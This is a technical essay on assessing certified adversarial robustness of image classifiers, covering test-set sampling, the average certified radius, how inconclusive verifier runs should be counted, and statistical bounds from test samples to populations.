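Verification is slow, so researchers often use only part of the test set. According to Mangal and colleagues, evaluations of smoothing on ImageNet typically use 1% of the validation images. How researchers choose the images can matter more than how many they use. On ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with a radius of 1/255 in the maximum norm, De Palma's method had a certified accuracy of 14.1% on the full test set, averaged over networks from different training runs. One of those networks had a certified accuracy of 5.6% on the first 500 images. A random sample of 500 would rarely be off by more than about three points, and the networks varied little, so the first 500 images were probably harder than the rest. This can happen if the files are ordered,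 for example by class.

On Tiny ImageNet, another reduced version of ImageNet, the first 500 images were easier than the full set. Certified accuracy was 32.6% on those images but averaged 27.6% on the full set. The 32.6% is even higher than the same network's empirical robust accuracy on the full set, 32.3%, which would be impossible if both were measured on the same images. An assessor who can run only 500 proofs can avoid this problem by choosing the images at random.

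The developer's tuning also affects the result. Training settings control a trade-off between clean and certified accuracy, and papers usually report one setting. Kaulen and colleagues searched many settings for each method. For CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, they raised the clean accuracy at radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10 from 71.5% to 76.8% and the certified accuracy from 54.0% to 59.9%. Part of the apparent progress since then reflects how thoroughly researchers tuned each method. Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly choose settings by test-set results, and that every method did worse on the test set at this radius when settings were chosen on held-out training images instead. An assessor should ask whether the test images were used to select the network, because if they were, the reported figure is probably too high.

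### The average certified radius

Papers on randomized smoothing often reduce the curve to one number, the average certified radius. This is the mean certified radius over the test set, counting zero for inputs that the classifier mislabels or on which CERTIFY abstains. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, surveyed 13 conference papers and found ten that modified the network and claimed a record. Seven of the ten based the claim on the average radius alone, without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

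Sun and colleagues object that very large radii on easy inputs can hide complete failure on hard ones. In their example, a test set has two equally common classes, with σ = 1 and α = 0.001. A constant classifier is right on half of the inputs, and all noisy copies agree. A second classifier is right on every input, with 90% of the noisy copies agreeing. Their average radii depend on the number of noisy copies:

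| Noisy copies per input | Constant classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice, although neither classifier has changed. The constant classifier stays ahead beyond 200 copies. With the usual 100,000 copies, it would reach about 1.9, compared with 1.26 for the second classifier. Yet at a radius of 1, certified accuracy is 100% for the second classifier and 50% for the constant one.

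This happens because the radius, ε = σΦ⁻¹(p), grows steeply as p approaches 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much radius as raising p from zero to 0.76. Sun and colleagues found that training methods with a higher average radius on CIFAR-10 had improved p on easy images but reduced it on hard ones, compared with simple training on noisy images. They then set a new record for average radius with simple changes such as discarding hard images during training. This is strong evidence that average radius is a poor metric, at least for an assessor who cares about every class of input. Sun and colleagues propose instead reporting the distribution of p over the test set, which an assessor can convert into certified accuracy at any radius.

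### Recent results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table lists results published in 2026. CC-Dist is De Palma's method for training a network to imitate an adversarially trained one. The MTL-IBP and IBP results are from Kaulen and colleagues, who chose the settings on the test set to match earlier papers. HyCAS, a network with built-in randomness, comes from *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026).

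| Data set | Norm | Radius | Network | Basis of certificate | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum | 2/255 | CC-Dist | Branch and bound | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum | 2/255 | MTL-IBP | Branch and bound | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum | 8/255 | CC-Dist | Branch and bound | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum | 8/255 | IBP | Branch and bound | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 36/255 | LipNeXt | Lipschitz bound | 81.7% |
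| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 108/255 | LipNeXt | Lipschitz bound | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 0.75 | HyCAS | Noise, σ = 0.25 or 0.5 | 44.3% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean | 36/255 | LipNeXt | Lipschitz bound | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean | 1 | LipNeXt | Lipschitz bound | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean | 1.5 | HyCAS | Noise, σ = 0.5 | 32.7% |

At 8/255, IBP, the oldest and simplest of these training methods, does as well as the newest when properly tuned. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled for methods based on interval bounds. De Palma notes that Lipschitz-based networks do better at 8/255, so 35% is not the limit for certification in general.

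The CIFAR-10 results for LipNeXt in this table depend on extra training images from an image generator. Without them, the best certified accuracy at 36/255 was 73.2%.

The HyCAS paper also reports a certified accuracy of 8.52% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.25. That radius is 8σ, but 100,000 samples certify only 3.81σ even when they are unanimous. The standard CERTIFY procedure would need about 10¹⁶ samples per image to reach 8σ, so the result must have some other basis. An assessor would have to examine the proof before relying on it.

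### Why 100% may be out of reach

Some inputs have no certain label. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, show a picture that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. If 70% of the animals that produce exactly this picture are cats, the best possible classifier answers "cat" and is wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes error is the average of this unavoidable error over all inputs:

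Bayes error = E[1 − maxₖ P(y = k | x)].

Requiring robustness can lower the attainable accuracy further, even when every label is certain. Suppose the input is a single number spread evenly between 0 and 1, with true label A below 0.5 and B above it. A classifier that switches from A to B at 0.5 has a clean accuracy of 100%. But at a radius of 0.1, a perturbation can move any input between 0.4 and 0.6 across the switch point, so robust accuracy is 80%, and moving the switch point can't raise it. If no inputs fell between 0.4 and 0.6, robust accuracy could reach 100%, because the classes would be separated by twice the radius, as Mangal and colleagues require.

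Zhang and Sun estimate the limit for real data. They spread each input's probability evenly over the ball around it, which makes neighbouring classes overlap more, and derive a limit from the overlap and the borders between classes. For CIFAR-10, they estimate a limit of 67.49% for any training method. They compare this with the best certified accuracy of 2023, 62.84% at a radius of 2/255 in the maximum norm. The 2026 results at that radius, 64.4% and 64.5%, are still below the estimated limit.

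The estimate of 67.49% may be too low. Brau and colleagues give 74% as the best empirical robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the standard benchmark uses the larger radius of 8/255. If 67.49% were the true limit at 2/255, attacks must have missed adversarial examples for at least 6.5% of the test images. That is possible, since empirical robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. But if Mangal and colleagues are right that image classes are well separated, the limit would be close to 100%. An assessor shouldn't demand 100% where classes overlap, but needs evidence from the task itself, such as how often people disagree about the labels, before attributing a low figure to overlap.

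## How inconclusive verifier results should be counted

Inconclusive verifier runs, like overlapping classes, can keep certified accuracy below 100%. In the example of 1,000 test inputs, 70 runs ended with neither a proof nor a counterexample. Certified accuracy counts those inputs as failures. Some papers leave such inputs out of the calculation, which can raise the reported figure by more than ten points.

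### How a run can end

A verifier's run on a correctly labelled input can end in six ways:

- The verifier finds a proof. If the verifier is sound, the classifier is robust at this input.
- The verifier finds a counterexample. Anyone can check it by running the classifier on it.
- The verifier stops without an answer, because time has run out or its bounds are too weak.
- Memory runs out. Branch and bound is prone to this because it has to store every case it has not yet settled.
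- The verifier does not support the network, for example because it has no method for bounding one of the network's functions.
- A numerical error spoils the result. The program may crash, or it may report a counterexample that turns out to keep the original label.

The last four are inconclusive results. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, measured how often such results occur when the right answer is known. They built 225 verification problems in which the network is robust and gave five verifiers 600 seconds for each. For 203 of the problems, a mathematical argument or an exact optimisation establishes robustness without any of these verifiers. The evidence for the other 22 is weaker, because it comes from a numerical search that started from 50 random points and found no place where the label changes.

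| Verifier | Proof | Counterexample | No answer | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

All eight counterexamples are false. Troxell and colleagues attribute many such errors to numerical tolerances. For instance, several verifiers reported a counterexample when the radius was 99.9% of the exact distance to the decision boundary.

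Inconclusive results are far more common for tools that check a network's program code instead of its mathematical description. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) ran eight such tools on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of runs, an incorrect verdict in 3%, and no verdict in about 86%. The tools do not fully support the standard mathematics library, but supplying the missing functions as code did not visibly improve the results.

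### Why an inconclusive result is not evidence either way

Of the 32 problems that α,β-CROWN left unresolved, 26 have independent proofs of robustness. A timeout is therefore not evidence that the classifier lacks robustness at that input.

One family of these problems shows how a verifier can fail to prove that a simple robust network is robust. In the basic example, the input t lies between −1 and 1, and the score is the larger of max(0, 0.1 + t) and max(0, 0.1 − t). Since 0.1 + t and 0.1 − t add up to 0.2, the larger is at least 0.1 and the score is always positive. A verifier that bounds the two ReLUs separately finds that each can be zero, and it has to split into cases to rule out both being zero at once. The 14 networks in the test combine up to 128 such pairs. PyRAT proved all 14 robust, α,β-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2. All four verifiers were given the same networks and inputs,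 so the different results reflect the verifiers.

A timeout is not evidence of robustness either. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that α,β-CROWN found 1,082 counterexamples in the regular track, while NeuralSAT found 1,055 on the same 16 benchmarks. NeuralSAT therefore missed at least 27.

### Three ways of counting

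The assessor can count the 70 inconclusive inputs as not certified, drop them, or report the lowest and highest values that true robust accuracy could have:

| Treatment of the 70 inputs | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not certified | 780/1,000 | 78.0% |
| Dropped | 780/930 | 83.9% |
| Dropped, along with the 50 mislabelled inputs | 780/880 | 88.6% |
| Both ends | 780/1,000 to 850/1,000 | 78.0% to 85.0% |

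The interval in the last row is what statisticians call a worst-case bound for missing data. Give each test input the value 1 if the classifier is correct and robust there, and 0 otherwise. True robust accuracy is the average of these values. The value is 1 for the 780 inputs with a proof and 0 for the 50 mislabelled inputs and the 100 with a counterexample. For the other 70 it is unknown, but it must be 0 or 1, so together they add between 0 and 70 to the total. With P proofs and U inconclusive results among m test inputs,

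P/m ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ (P + U)/m.

The width of the interval is U/m, here 7 percentage points. Any number of the 70 inconclusive inputs could be robust, so no narrower interval is safe without further evidence or an assumption. The interval also depends on the proofs and counterexamples being correct, and a false proof would make the lower end too high. It applies only to these 1,000 inputs, so a claim about the population they came from must also allow for sampling error.

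If the verifier does not support the network, every correctly classified input is inconclusive. The interval then runs from 0% to the clean accuracy of 95.0%, which is correct because the assessor has learned nothing about robustness.

### The case for dropping inconclusive inputs

Dropping the 70 inputs is reasonable if timeouts are unrelated to robustness. If a share q of the 70 inputs is robust, true robust accuracy is (780 + 70q)/1,000. When timeouts are unrelated to robustness, q should be about 88.6%, the robust share of the other correctly labelled inputs, which makes true robust accuracy about 84.2%.

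So 83.9% is slightly too low even under the assumption meant to justify it. Its denominator excludes the 70 correctly labelled inputs that timed out but includes all 50 mislabelled ones, which never time out because a single run of the classifier shows that they are mislabelled.

Dropping inconclusive inputs also makes a classifier look better when the assessor searches less thoroughly for counterexamples. If the assessor skips the attacks and uses a verifier that can only find proofs, the 100 inputs with counterexamples become inconclusive. Dropping them raises the result from 83.9% to 780/830, or 94.0%, and to 100% among correctly labelled inputs. Certified accuracy stays at 78.0%, and the interval widens to 78.0–95.0%.

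The assumption looks doubtful, because timeouts and robustness are probably related. Troxell and colleagues tested how timeouts depend on the gap between the edge of the ball and a known point of the decision boundary, using networks whose score is a polynomial of the input. α,β-CROWN proved robustness at all five inputs with a gap of 0.005, at four with a gap of 0.001, and at only one with a gap of 0.0001. The other runs reached the 300-second limit. Five inputs per setting is a small sample, and these are the networks with the weaker evidence of robustness. But the pattern makes sense, because a smaller gap requires tighter bounds, and the same gap determines whether the classifier is robust.

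The direction of the bias is harder to predict. Attacks quickly find most of the clearly fragile inputs, so the remaining inputs are more likely to be robust. But many of them may be close to the decision boundary, and perhaps only half of those are robust. If q is 50%, true robust accuracy is 81.5%, and dropping the inconclusive inputs overstates it.

Closeness to the boundary is also only one cause of timeouts. Troxell and colleagues estimate five quantities for each problem:

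- the smallest lead of the correct class over its rivals in a sample of points from the ball;
- the looseness of interval bounds relative to that lead;
- the share of ReLUs that could be either on or off within the ball;
- the number of different slopes that the lead has across the sampled points;
- the number of input values to which the lead is sensitive.

Only the first of these causes directly concerns the distance to failure. In a benchmark of networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 16 of the 90 problems had interval bounds several orders of magnitude looser than the rest, and Troxell and colleagues consider this the main obstacle in that benchmark. In the oval21 benchmark, seven problems had leads that depended on more than 1,000 input values, and at most two of the five verifiers could prove each one. The causes also interact. When the lead depended on few input values, the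 share of undecided ReLUs had little effect on the timeout rate. All the problems that Troxell and colleagues built themselves are robust, so the study cannot show what share of the inputs that time out on an ordinary test set are robust.

An assessor who wants a single estimate can run the verifier for much longer on a random sample of the 70 inputs. If those runs finish, they give a more direct estimate of q for this classifier and test set.

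### A published example

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, exclude timeouts from their robustness statistics for fairness, so that they compare methods only on cases with a definite answer. They study circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce the behaviour of the whole, and verify whether the outputs of the circuit and the full network stay close under every permitted change. Timeouts raise the same counting problem for this property as for classifier robustness.

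In the experiments that vary the input, about 1% of checks timed out on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, 1.6% on a set of traffic signs and 5% on an aircraft-taxiing task. In the other experiments, which vary the values fed into the circuit from the rest of the network, the rates were 2% for taxiing, 6.2% for traffic signs, 12% for MNIST and 31% for CIFAR-10.

In the last case, Hadad and colleagues report that 46.4% of the circuits found by one standard method were robust. The verifier timed out on 31 of the 100 circuits, and 46.4% of the remaining 69 is 32. The share of all 100 that are robust could therefore be anywhere from 32% to 63%, depending on how many of the timed-out circuits are robust. A second standard method has a reported rate of 33.3% and a corresponding range of 23% to 54%. These ranges overlap, so the published figures do not establish which standard method is better. They do support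 the main conclusion that both fall well short of the 100% that the new method reaches by verifying every step.

### When the choice hardly matters

The way of counting makes little difference if few results are inconclusive. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, ran α,β-CROWN on MNIST networks with two, four and six layers and published the number of each verdict. The table shows what these counts give under each method, as a share of the images with a recorded result:

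| Layers | Radius | Timeouts | Not certified | Dropped | Both ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.4% | 29.6% | 29.7% | 29.6% to 30.0% |
| 4 | 0.03 | 7.3% | 55.9% | 60.4% | 55.9% to 63.3% |
| 6 | 0.03 | 14.9% | 47.9% | 56.2% | 47.9% to 62.7% |
| 6 | 0.05 | 27.5% | 12.1% | 16.7% | 12.1% to 39.6% |

For the two-layer network, any of the methods would work. For the six-layer network at the larger radius, the upper end of the interval is more than three times the lower end. At a radius of 0.03, the intervals for the four-layer and six-layer networks overlap, so the results do not show which is more robust.

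A small timeout rate can still matter when few images are proved robust. One of the CIFAR-10 networks in the same study had 14 proofs and 38 timeouts among 667 images. Only 5.7% of the runs timed out, but the share of robust images could be anywhere from 2.1% to 7.8%.

The choice also matters less when the assessor only has to check whether the classifier meets a required level of true robust accuracy. In the running example, the classifier meets a 75% requirement even if none of the 70 inputs is robust, and it misses a 90% requirement even if all of them are. With an 80% requirement, the answer depends on how many of the 70 are robust, so the assessor should call the result undecided or do more work.

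### How the time limit becomes part of the result

Whether a problem times out depends on the time limit the assessor sets, so every certified accuracy from a search-based verifier is specific to the limit used. That limit often depends more on the total time available than on how hard the proofs are. In the 2025 competition, the proposer of each benchmark chose the limit for each problem, but the limits for one benchmark could not total more than six hours. A benchmark on classifying sentences has 1,080 problems with 20 seconds each, which uses exactly six hours. Another has 200 problems on vision transformers, a more complex kind of image network, and allows 100 seconds each.

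The scoring rules resemble the first way of counting, since a timeout, an error or an answer of "unknown" earned nothing. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, as in 2026. A tool that is right with probability p therefore gains 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average by answering, which is positive only if p is above 93.75%. This encourages developers to have their tools return "unknown" in doubtful cases. The 2025 rules also gave no bonus for speed, so a proof in the last second earned as much as an immediate one.

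An assessor should not read the share of problems that a tool solves in the competition as a certified accuracy. The vision transformer benchmark excludes images for which an attack found an adversarial example and images that a simple verifier could prove robust, so it contains only the difficult cases in between.

The competition report of Kaulen and colleagues also plots the number of problems each tool solves against running time. An assessor can draw the same kind of curve for a single classifier. Suppose the verifier in the running example proves robustness for 700 inputs within 10 seconds each, 770 within 100 seconds and 780 within 600 seconds. Raising the limit from 100 to 600 seconds added only 10 proofs, so raising it further would probably add few. If the curve were still rising steeply at 600 seconds, the 78.0% would depend more on the assessor's choice of time limit than on the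 classifier.

Such curves can flatten early. In Troxell and colleagues' experiments with polynomial networks, successful proofs took less than 10 seconds on average in every setting, while the other runs were still unfinished after 300 seconds. A flat curve does not rule out that more runs would finish with a longer time limit, because an assessor cannot tell from an unfinished run how much longer it needs.

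The time limit is also hard to interpret without knowing the hardware. Competition entrants could choose between similarly priced machines, one with 64 CPU cores and no GPU, the others with fewer cores and a GPU. Troxell and colleagues ran all five verifiers on a server with 32 CPU cores. This may have put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage, since it benefits greatly from a GPU.

### Narrowing the interval

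In the running example, each new proof raises the lower end of the interval by 0.1 percentage points, and each new counterexample lowers the upper end by the same amount. If longer runs prove 30 of the 70 inconclusive inputs robust and a stronger attack finds counterexamples for 20, the interval narrows from 78.0–85.0% to 81.0–83.0%.

It makes sense to run an attack first and spend the remaining time on inputs where it finds no adversarial example. Running a second verifier may resolve more of these inputs than giving the first one extra time. On the 30 problems of oval21, Marabou solved 20 and α,β-CROWN solved 15, while on the polynomial networks α,β-CROWN proved 16 of 22 and Marabou returned only errors. The assessor can combine results because a proof from any sound verifier counts, although every added tool has its own bugs.

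For exact proofs, the assessor may decide to keep running the verifier after seeing the first results, because a proof is valid however long it takes to find. The interval remains correct even if some inputs get more time than others. For certificates based on random noise, however, adding samples after a failed attempt uses up more of the permitted error probability.

### Whether every counterexample is a real failure

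The upper end of the interval treats each counterexample as a failure of the classifier. One reason to doubt this is that Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that, because of rounding, changed the output on one computer but not on another. They therefore published two sets of results, one that required an exact violation of the property and one that allowed a tolerance of 0.000001. An assessor should run every counterexample on the deployed version of the classifier and count the input as inconclusive if the label does not change.

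A counterexample can also be numerically correct without showing that the network made a mistake, because the right label may change within the ball. Afzal and colleagues call such a case a false positive. In their example, α,β-CROWN altered an image of a 0 until the network returned 6, but the altered image looks like a 6, so either label seems reasonable.

To count these cases, they needed to know which labels are acceptable for thousands of altered images. In place of human experts, they used nine other networks for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10, and accepted any label that about 30% of the group agreed on. By this test, 6.9% of the counterexamples on MNIST and 1.95% on CIFAR-10 were false positives, but each rate matches the counts for only one tested network at one radius. The counts over all the tested networks and radii give 5.7% for MNIST and 3.4% for CIFAR-10.

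Afzal and colleagues then checked the images by eye for one network from each data set. For the two-layer MNIST network at a radius of 0.03, the group of networks had flagged 48 of 695 counterexamples as false positives. The check found that 13 of those 48 were real failures and that 44 of the other 647 were false positives. The corrected total is 79 false positives out of 695, or 11.4%, although the paper gives 12.86%. For the CIFAR-10 network, the corrected rate was 5.7%. The group of networks had missed more false positives than it had wrongly flagged.

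A verifier stops at the first counterexample, and the same ball may also contain a real failure, so it would be a mistake to add 11% of the counterexamples back to the robust inputs. Afzal and colleagues tested this by rerunning α,β-CROWN on the same MNIST network, accepting only counterexamples whose label the group had not allowed for the original image. The number of images with a counterexample fell only from 695 to 682, and the number of proofs rose from 294 to 307. Most of the images with a false positive evidently had a real failure in the same ball.

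In this experiment, the correction raised the share of images with a proof by 1.3 percentage points, so false positives are probably a minor problem for this network and radius. They could matter more at larger radii or in tasks where small details determine the label. The assessor should therefore check a random sample of counterexamples before relying on the upper end. If some are false positives, the assessor can search again, excluding the acceptable labels, to see whether real failures remain.

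### What to require in a report

From the developer or the testing laboratory, an assessor should require:

- the number of test inputs and the number with each verdict, listing timeouts, memory failures, unsupported networks and numerical errors separately;
- certified accuracy as a share of all test inputs, with inconclusive results counted as not certified;
- the upper end of the interval, together with the attacks that produced it;
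- the verifier and its version, the time limit for each input and the hardware;
- a curve of proofs against running time, if the inconclusive results are numerous enough to affect the conclusion;
- confirmation that someone ran every counterexample on the deployed classifier, and the result of looking at a sample of them;
- a file with the verdict for each input, so that others can recalculate the figures or continue the unfinished runs.

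If a report gives its result only as a percentage of decided inputs, the assessor needs the number of inconclusive inputs to calculate certified accuracy. Without that number, the assessor cannot use the percentage to make a claim about the whole test set.

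## From a test sample to the population it came from

The 780 proofs in the running example cover only 780 balls, so they imply nothing about a 1,001st input, which may lie far from all of them. If the 1,000 test inputs are a random sample, the assessor can still make a claim about the rate at which inputs pass in the population they were drawn from, but not about which individual inputs pass.

That rate is the population certified accuracy, the probability that a fresh input from the sampled distribution is correctly classified and certified. Suppose that the test inputs are independent draws from that distribution, and that the assessor fixed the classifier, the verifier, the time limit and the radius before seeing any results. The number of test inputs that are correctly classified and certified then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 1,000 tosses of a biased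 coin. The assessor has to estimate the population certified accuracy from that count.

### How far the rate can lie below the count

Hoeffding's inequality applies to m independent outcomes that lie between 0 and 1. The probability that their average exceeds the true average by t or more is at most exp(−2mt²). Setting this equal to an error allowance δ and solving for t gives

t = √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)).

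*COIN* (2025), a method for limiting the error rate of question-answering systems, derives a bound in the same way. Mangal and colleagues suggest using the inequality to link measured certified accuracy to the population rate. With 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, t is 3.9 percentage points, so the population certified accuracy is at least 78.0 − 3.9 = 74.1%.

The confidence level, 1 − δ or 95%, is the probability, over the random choice of sample, that the procedure gives a true bound. If many assessors each drew their own sample, at most about 5% of them would report a bound above the true rate.

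The Clopper-Pearson bound, which CERTIFY applies to noisy copies of one image, also works for a count of test inputs. For 780 yeses out of 1,000, it gives about 75.7%. This is better than Hoeffding's 74.1% because Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for the most variable outcomes possible, while the binomial calculation uses the actual variability of a yes-or-no outcome. The gap narrows as the sample grows:

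| Test inputs | Certified accuracy | Hoeffding bound | Exact binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 65.8% | 70.1% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 74.1% | 75.7% |
| 10,000 | 78% | 76.8% | 77.3% |

Many textbooks instead use a normal approximation, which subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard error from the sample rate. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for assessing control policies learned by trial and error, rejects this approximation because the resulting bound holds less often than stated when the rate is near 0 or 1. In the worst case, when all 1,000 inputs pass, the estimated standard error is zero and the formula puts the population rate at exactly 100%.

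Each of these bounds applies to one radius chosen in advance. An assessor who wants to choose the radius afterwards needs a bound that holds for all radii at once.

### Carrying the inconclusive inputs through

The 70 inconclusive inputs leave the number of robust test inputs unknown, but it lies between 780 and 850. The exact lower and upper bounds both rise with this number, so the lower bound calculated from 780 is no higher than the one the true number would give, and the upper bound calculated from 850 is no lower. The population's true robust accuracy is therefore at least 75.7% and at most 86.8%, each with 95% confidence.

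For both limits to hold together with 95% confidence, the assessor can allow each a 2.5% chance of error. The interval is then 75.3% to 87.2%. Inconclusive inputs account for 7.0 points of its 11.9-point width, and sampling accounts for the other 4.9. With ten times as many inputs and the same proportions, the sampling part would shrink to about 1.5 points, but the 7.0 points would remain. Beyond a certain sample size, the assessor narrows the interval more by settling inconclusive cases than by adding inputs. As with the interval for the test set, the limits stay valid even if some inputs get more time than others.

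### Subtracting α for certificates based on noise

Certificates from randomized smoothing can be false, so a pass no longer guarantees that the smoothed classifier is robust. Let q be the population rate of passes, meaning that CERTIFY returns the correct label and a large enough radius, and let r be the rate at which the smoothed classifier is truly correct and robust. A pass can happen in two ways. The classifier may be correct and robust at the input, which has probability r. Otherwise, CERTIFY passes the input with probability at most α. Therefore

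q ≤ r + α(1 − r) ≤ r + α,

and r is at least q − α. The assessor calculates a lower bound on q from the count and subtracts α. In the running example with α = 0.001, this turns 75.7% into 75.6%.

The assessor doesn't also need to reduce the confidence level to allow for false certificates, because the count already includes them as possible outcomes of a trial. The longer correction described earlier, with the square root, is for a fixed test set, where only the noise is random. Here each trial consists of a random input and its random noise. The trials are independent only if each input gets fresh noise, so an assessor who reuses the same 100,000 noise patterns for every image can't use the binomial bound this way.

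Sampling error usually matters far more than α. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* reports 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, based on 500 images, so the exact lower bound for the population is about 45%. Subtracting α lowers that bound by another 0.1 percentage points.

The Bonferroni correction is stricter because it covers every certificate in the table at once. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) applies it to every class as well as every test point, dividing α by 10,000 for 1,000 points and ten classes. That paper concerns tampering with training data, and its certificates come from the votes of a set of trained models. If the same models vote on every test point, one unlucky set could produce many false certificates at once. The correction is still valid in that case because it does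 not require the errors to be independent.

### What the rate guarantees under attack

Population certified accuracy describes inputs that nobody has altered. By the theorem of Mangal and colleagues mentioned earlier, it is also a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Write F*(x) for the true label of x, and let an attacker add to each input x a change a(x) of size at most ε. Then, for every such attacker,

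population certified accuracy ≤ P(F(x + a(x)) = F*(x + a(x))).

When the classifier labels an input correctly and has a certificate for it, the certificate guarantees that the altered input gets the same label. If the true label is constant within the ball, that label is also correct for the altered input, so the input survives the attack. Other inputs may also survive, so the number of survivors is at least the number of correct and certified inputs.

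The attacker may know every detail of the network, pick a different change for each input and choose at random among several. With the exact bound, the assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that accuracy is at least 75.7% under any attack within the radius. Besides a sound verifier, the theorem needs three assumptions:

- **The original inputs come from the sampled distribution.** A new camera or a change of season can break this assumption. So can an attacker who chooses which inputs arrive, for example by submitting one misclassified image over and over.
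- **The true label is constant in the ball around each input.** This fails in cases such as the faint diagnostic spot mentioned earlier.
- **Inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart.** This fails if two almost identical scans belong to patients with different diagnoses.

Separation adds little to the proof because constant labels already imply it, but unlike constant labels, it can be compared with data. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) tested for separation in MNIST, CIFAR-10, a set of photographed house numbers and a part of ImageNet. It measured the maximum-norm distance from each training and test image to the nearest training image of another class. Apart from a handful of very noisy examples, the classes were separated at the radii researchers commonly use.

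These measurements support the assumption but can't establish it. The theorem requires separation for every input that the distribution can produce, and the smallest distance between classes can only shrink as a data set grows. But if the true label changes somewhere in the ball for at most 1% of inputs, the same proof works for the others, and the guarantee falls by at most one percentage point, to no less than 74.7%. The assessor can estimate this share by having people look at altered versions of a random sample of inputs.

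### When every test input passes

Suppose that all 1,000 test inputs are correctly classified and certified. If the same is true of a fraction p of the population, the probability of this result is p¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when p is 0.05^(1/1000), or about 99.7%. A perfect result on 1,000 inputs is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, where a failure is any input that is misclassified or has no certificate. The same formula limits the radius that randomized smoothing can certify, with noisy copies of an input in place of test inputs.

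At 95% confidence, the largest compatible failure rate is about 3/m for m inputs without a failure. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the assessor needs about 30,000 successes in a row, and a single failure raises the requirement by more than half:

| Failure rate to rule out | Inputs needed with no failure | Inputs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
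| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

The number of successes needed depends heavily on the choice of bound. With Hoeffding's inequality, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 150 million successes, because the inequality does not use the variance of the outcomes, which is small when almost all of them are successes.

The usual test sets are too small for such claims. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have 10,000 test images each, so even a perfect result could not rule out a failure rate of 2 in 10,000. Real results are also far from perfect, even on one of the easiest tasks in the field. In *CTBENCH*, a benchmark that compares certified training methods under equal conditions, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) report a best certified accuracy of 98.52% on MNIST at a radius of 0.1 in the maximum norm, which is 148 failures in 10,000.

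### Networks that differ only in their random seed

All the bounds so far concern one network with fixed coefficients. Developers often retrain, and each training run depends on a number called the seed, which determines the network's random starting coefficients and the order of the training examples. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much certified robustness depends on the seed.

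Le and Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST and ten on a NASA data set of Mars surface images, to recognise frost. Within each group, the networks differed only in their seed. Training stopped when test accuracy reached 99.4% for MNIST and 84% for Mars. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test inputs for each network, with five minutes per input, and counted the proofs at several radii in the maximum norm. They also split the 100 inputs into the first 50 and the last 50 and calculated the correlation between the ten networks' scores on the two halves. The correlation would be 1 if the scores agreed perfectly and near 0 if a network's score on one half did not help predict its score on the other.

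| Data set | Radius | Mean share proved | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.966 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.834 |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points | 0.416 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.311 |
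| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 points | 0.455 |
| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 points | 0.576 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.733 |

The largest gap between the best and the worst network was 83 points. Accuracy hardly varied (the standard deviation was 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on Mars), partly because training stopped at the same accuracy for every seed.

The MNIST result is convincing evidence that the networks differ in how much a verifier can prove about them. If the differences came from luck with particular test inputs, a network that did well on one half of the inputs would often do worse on the other, and this hardly ever happened. The score counts only successful proofs, so some networks with low scores may be less robust and others merely harder to verify.

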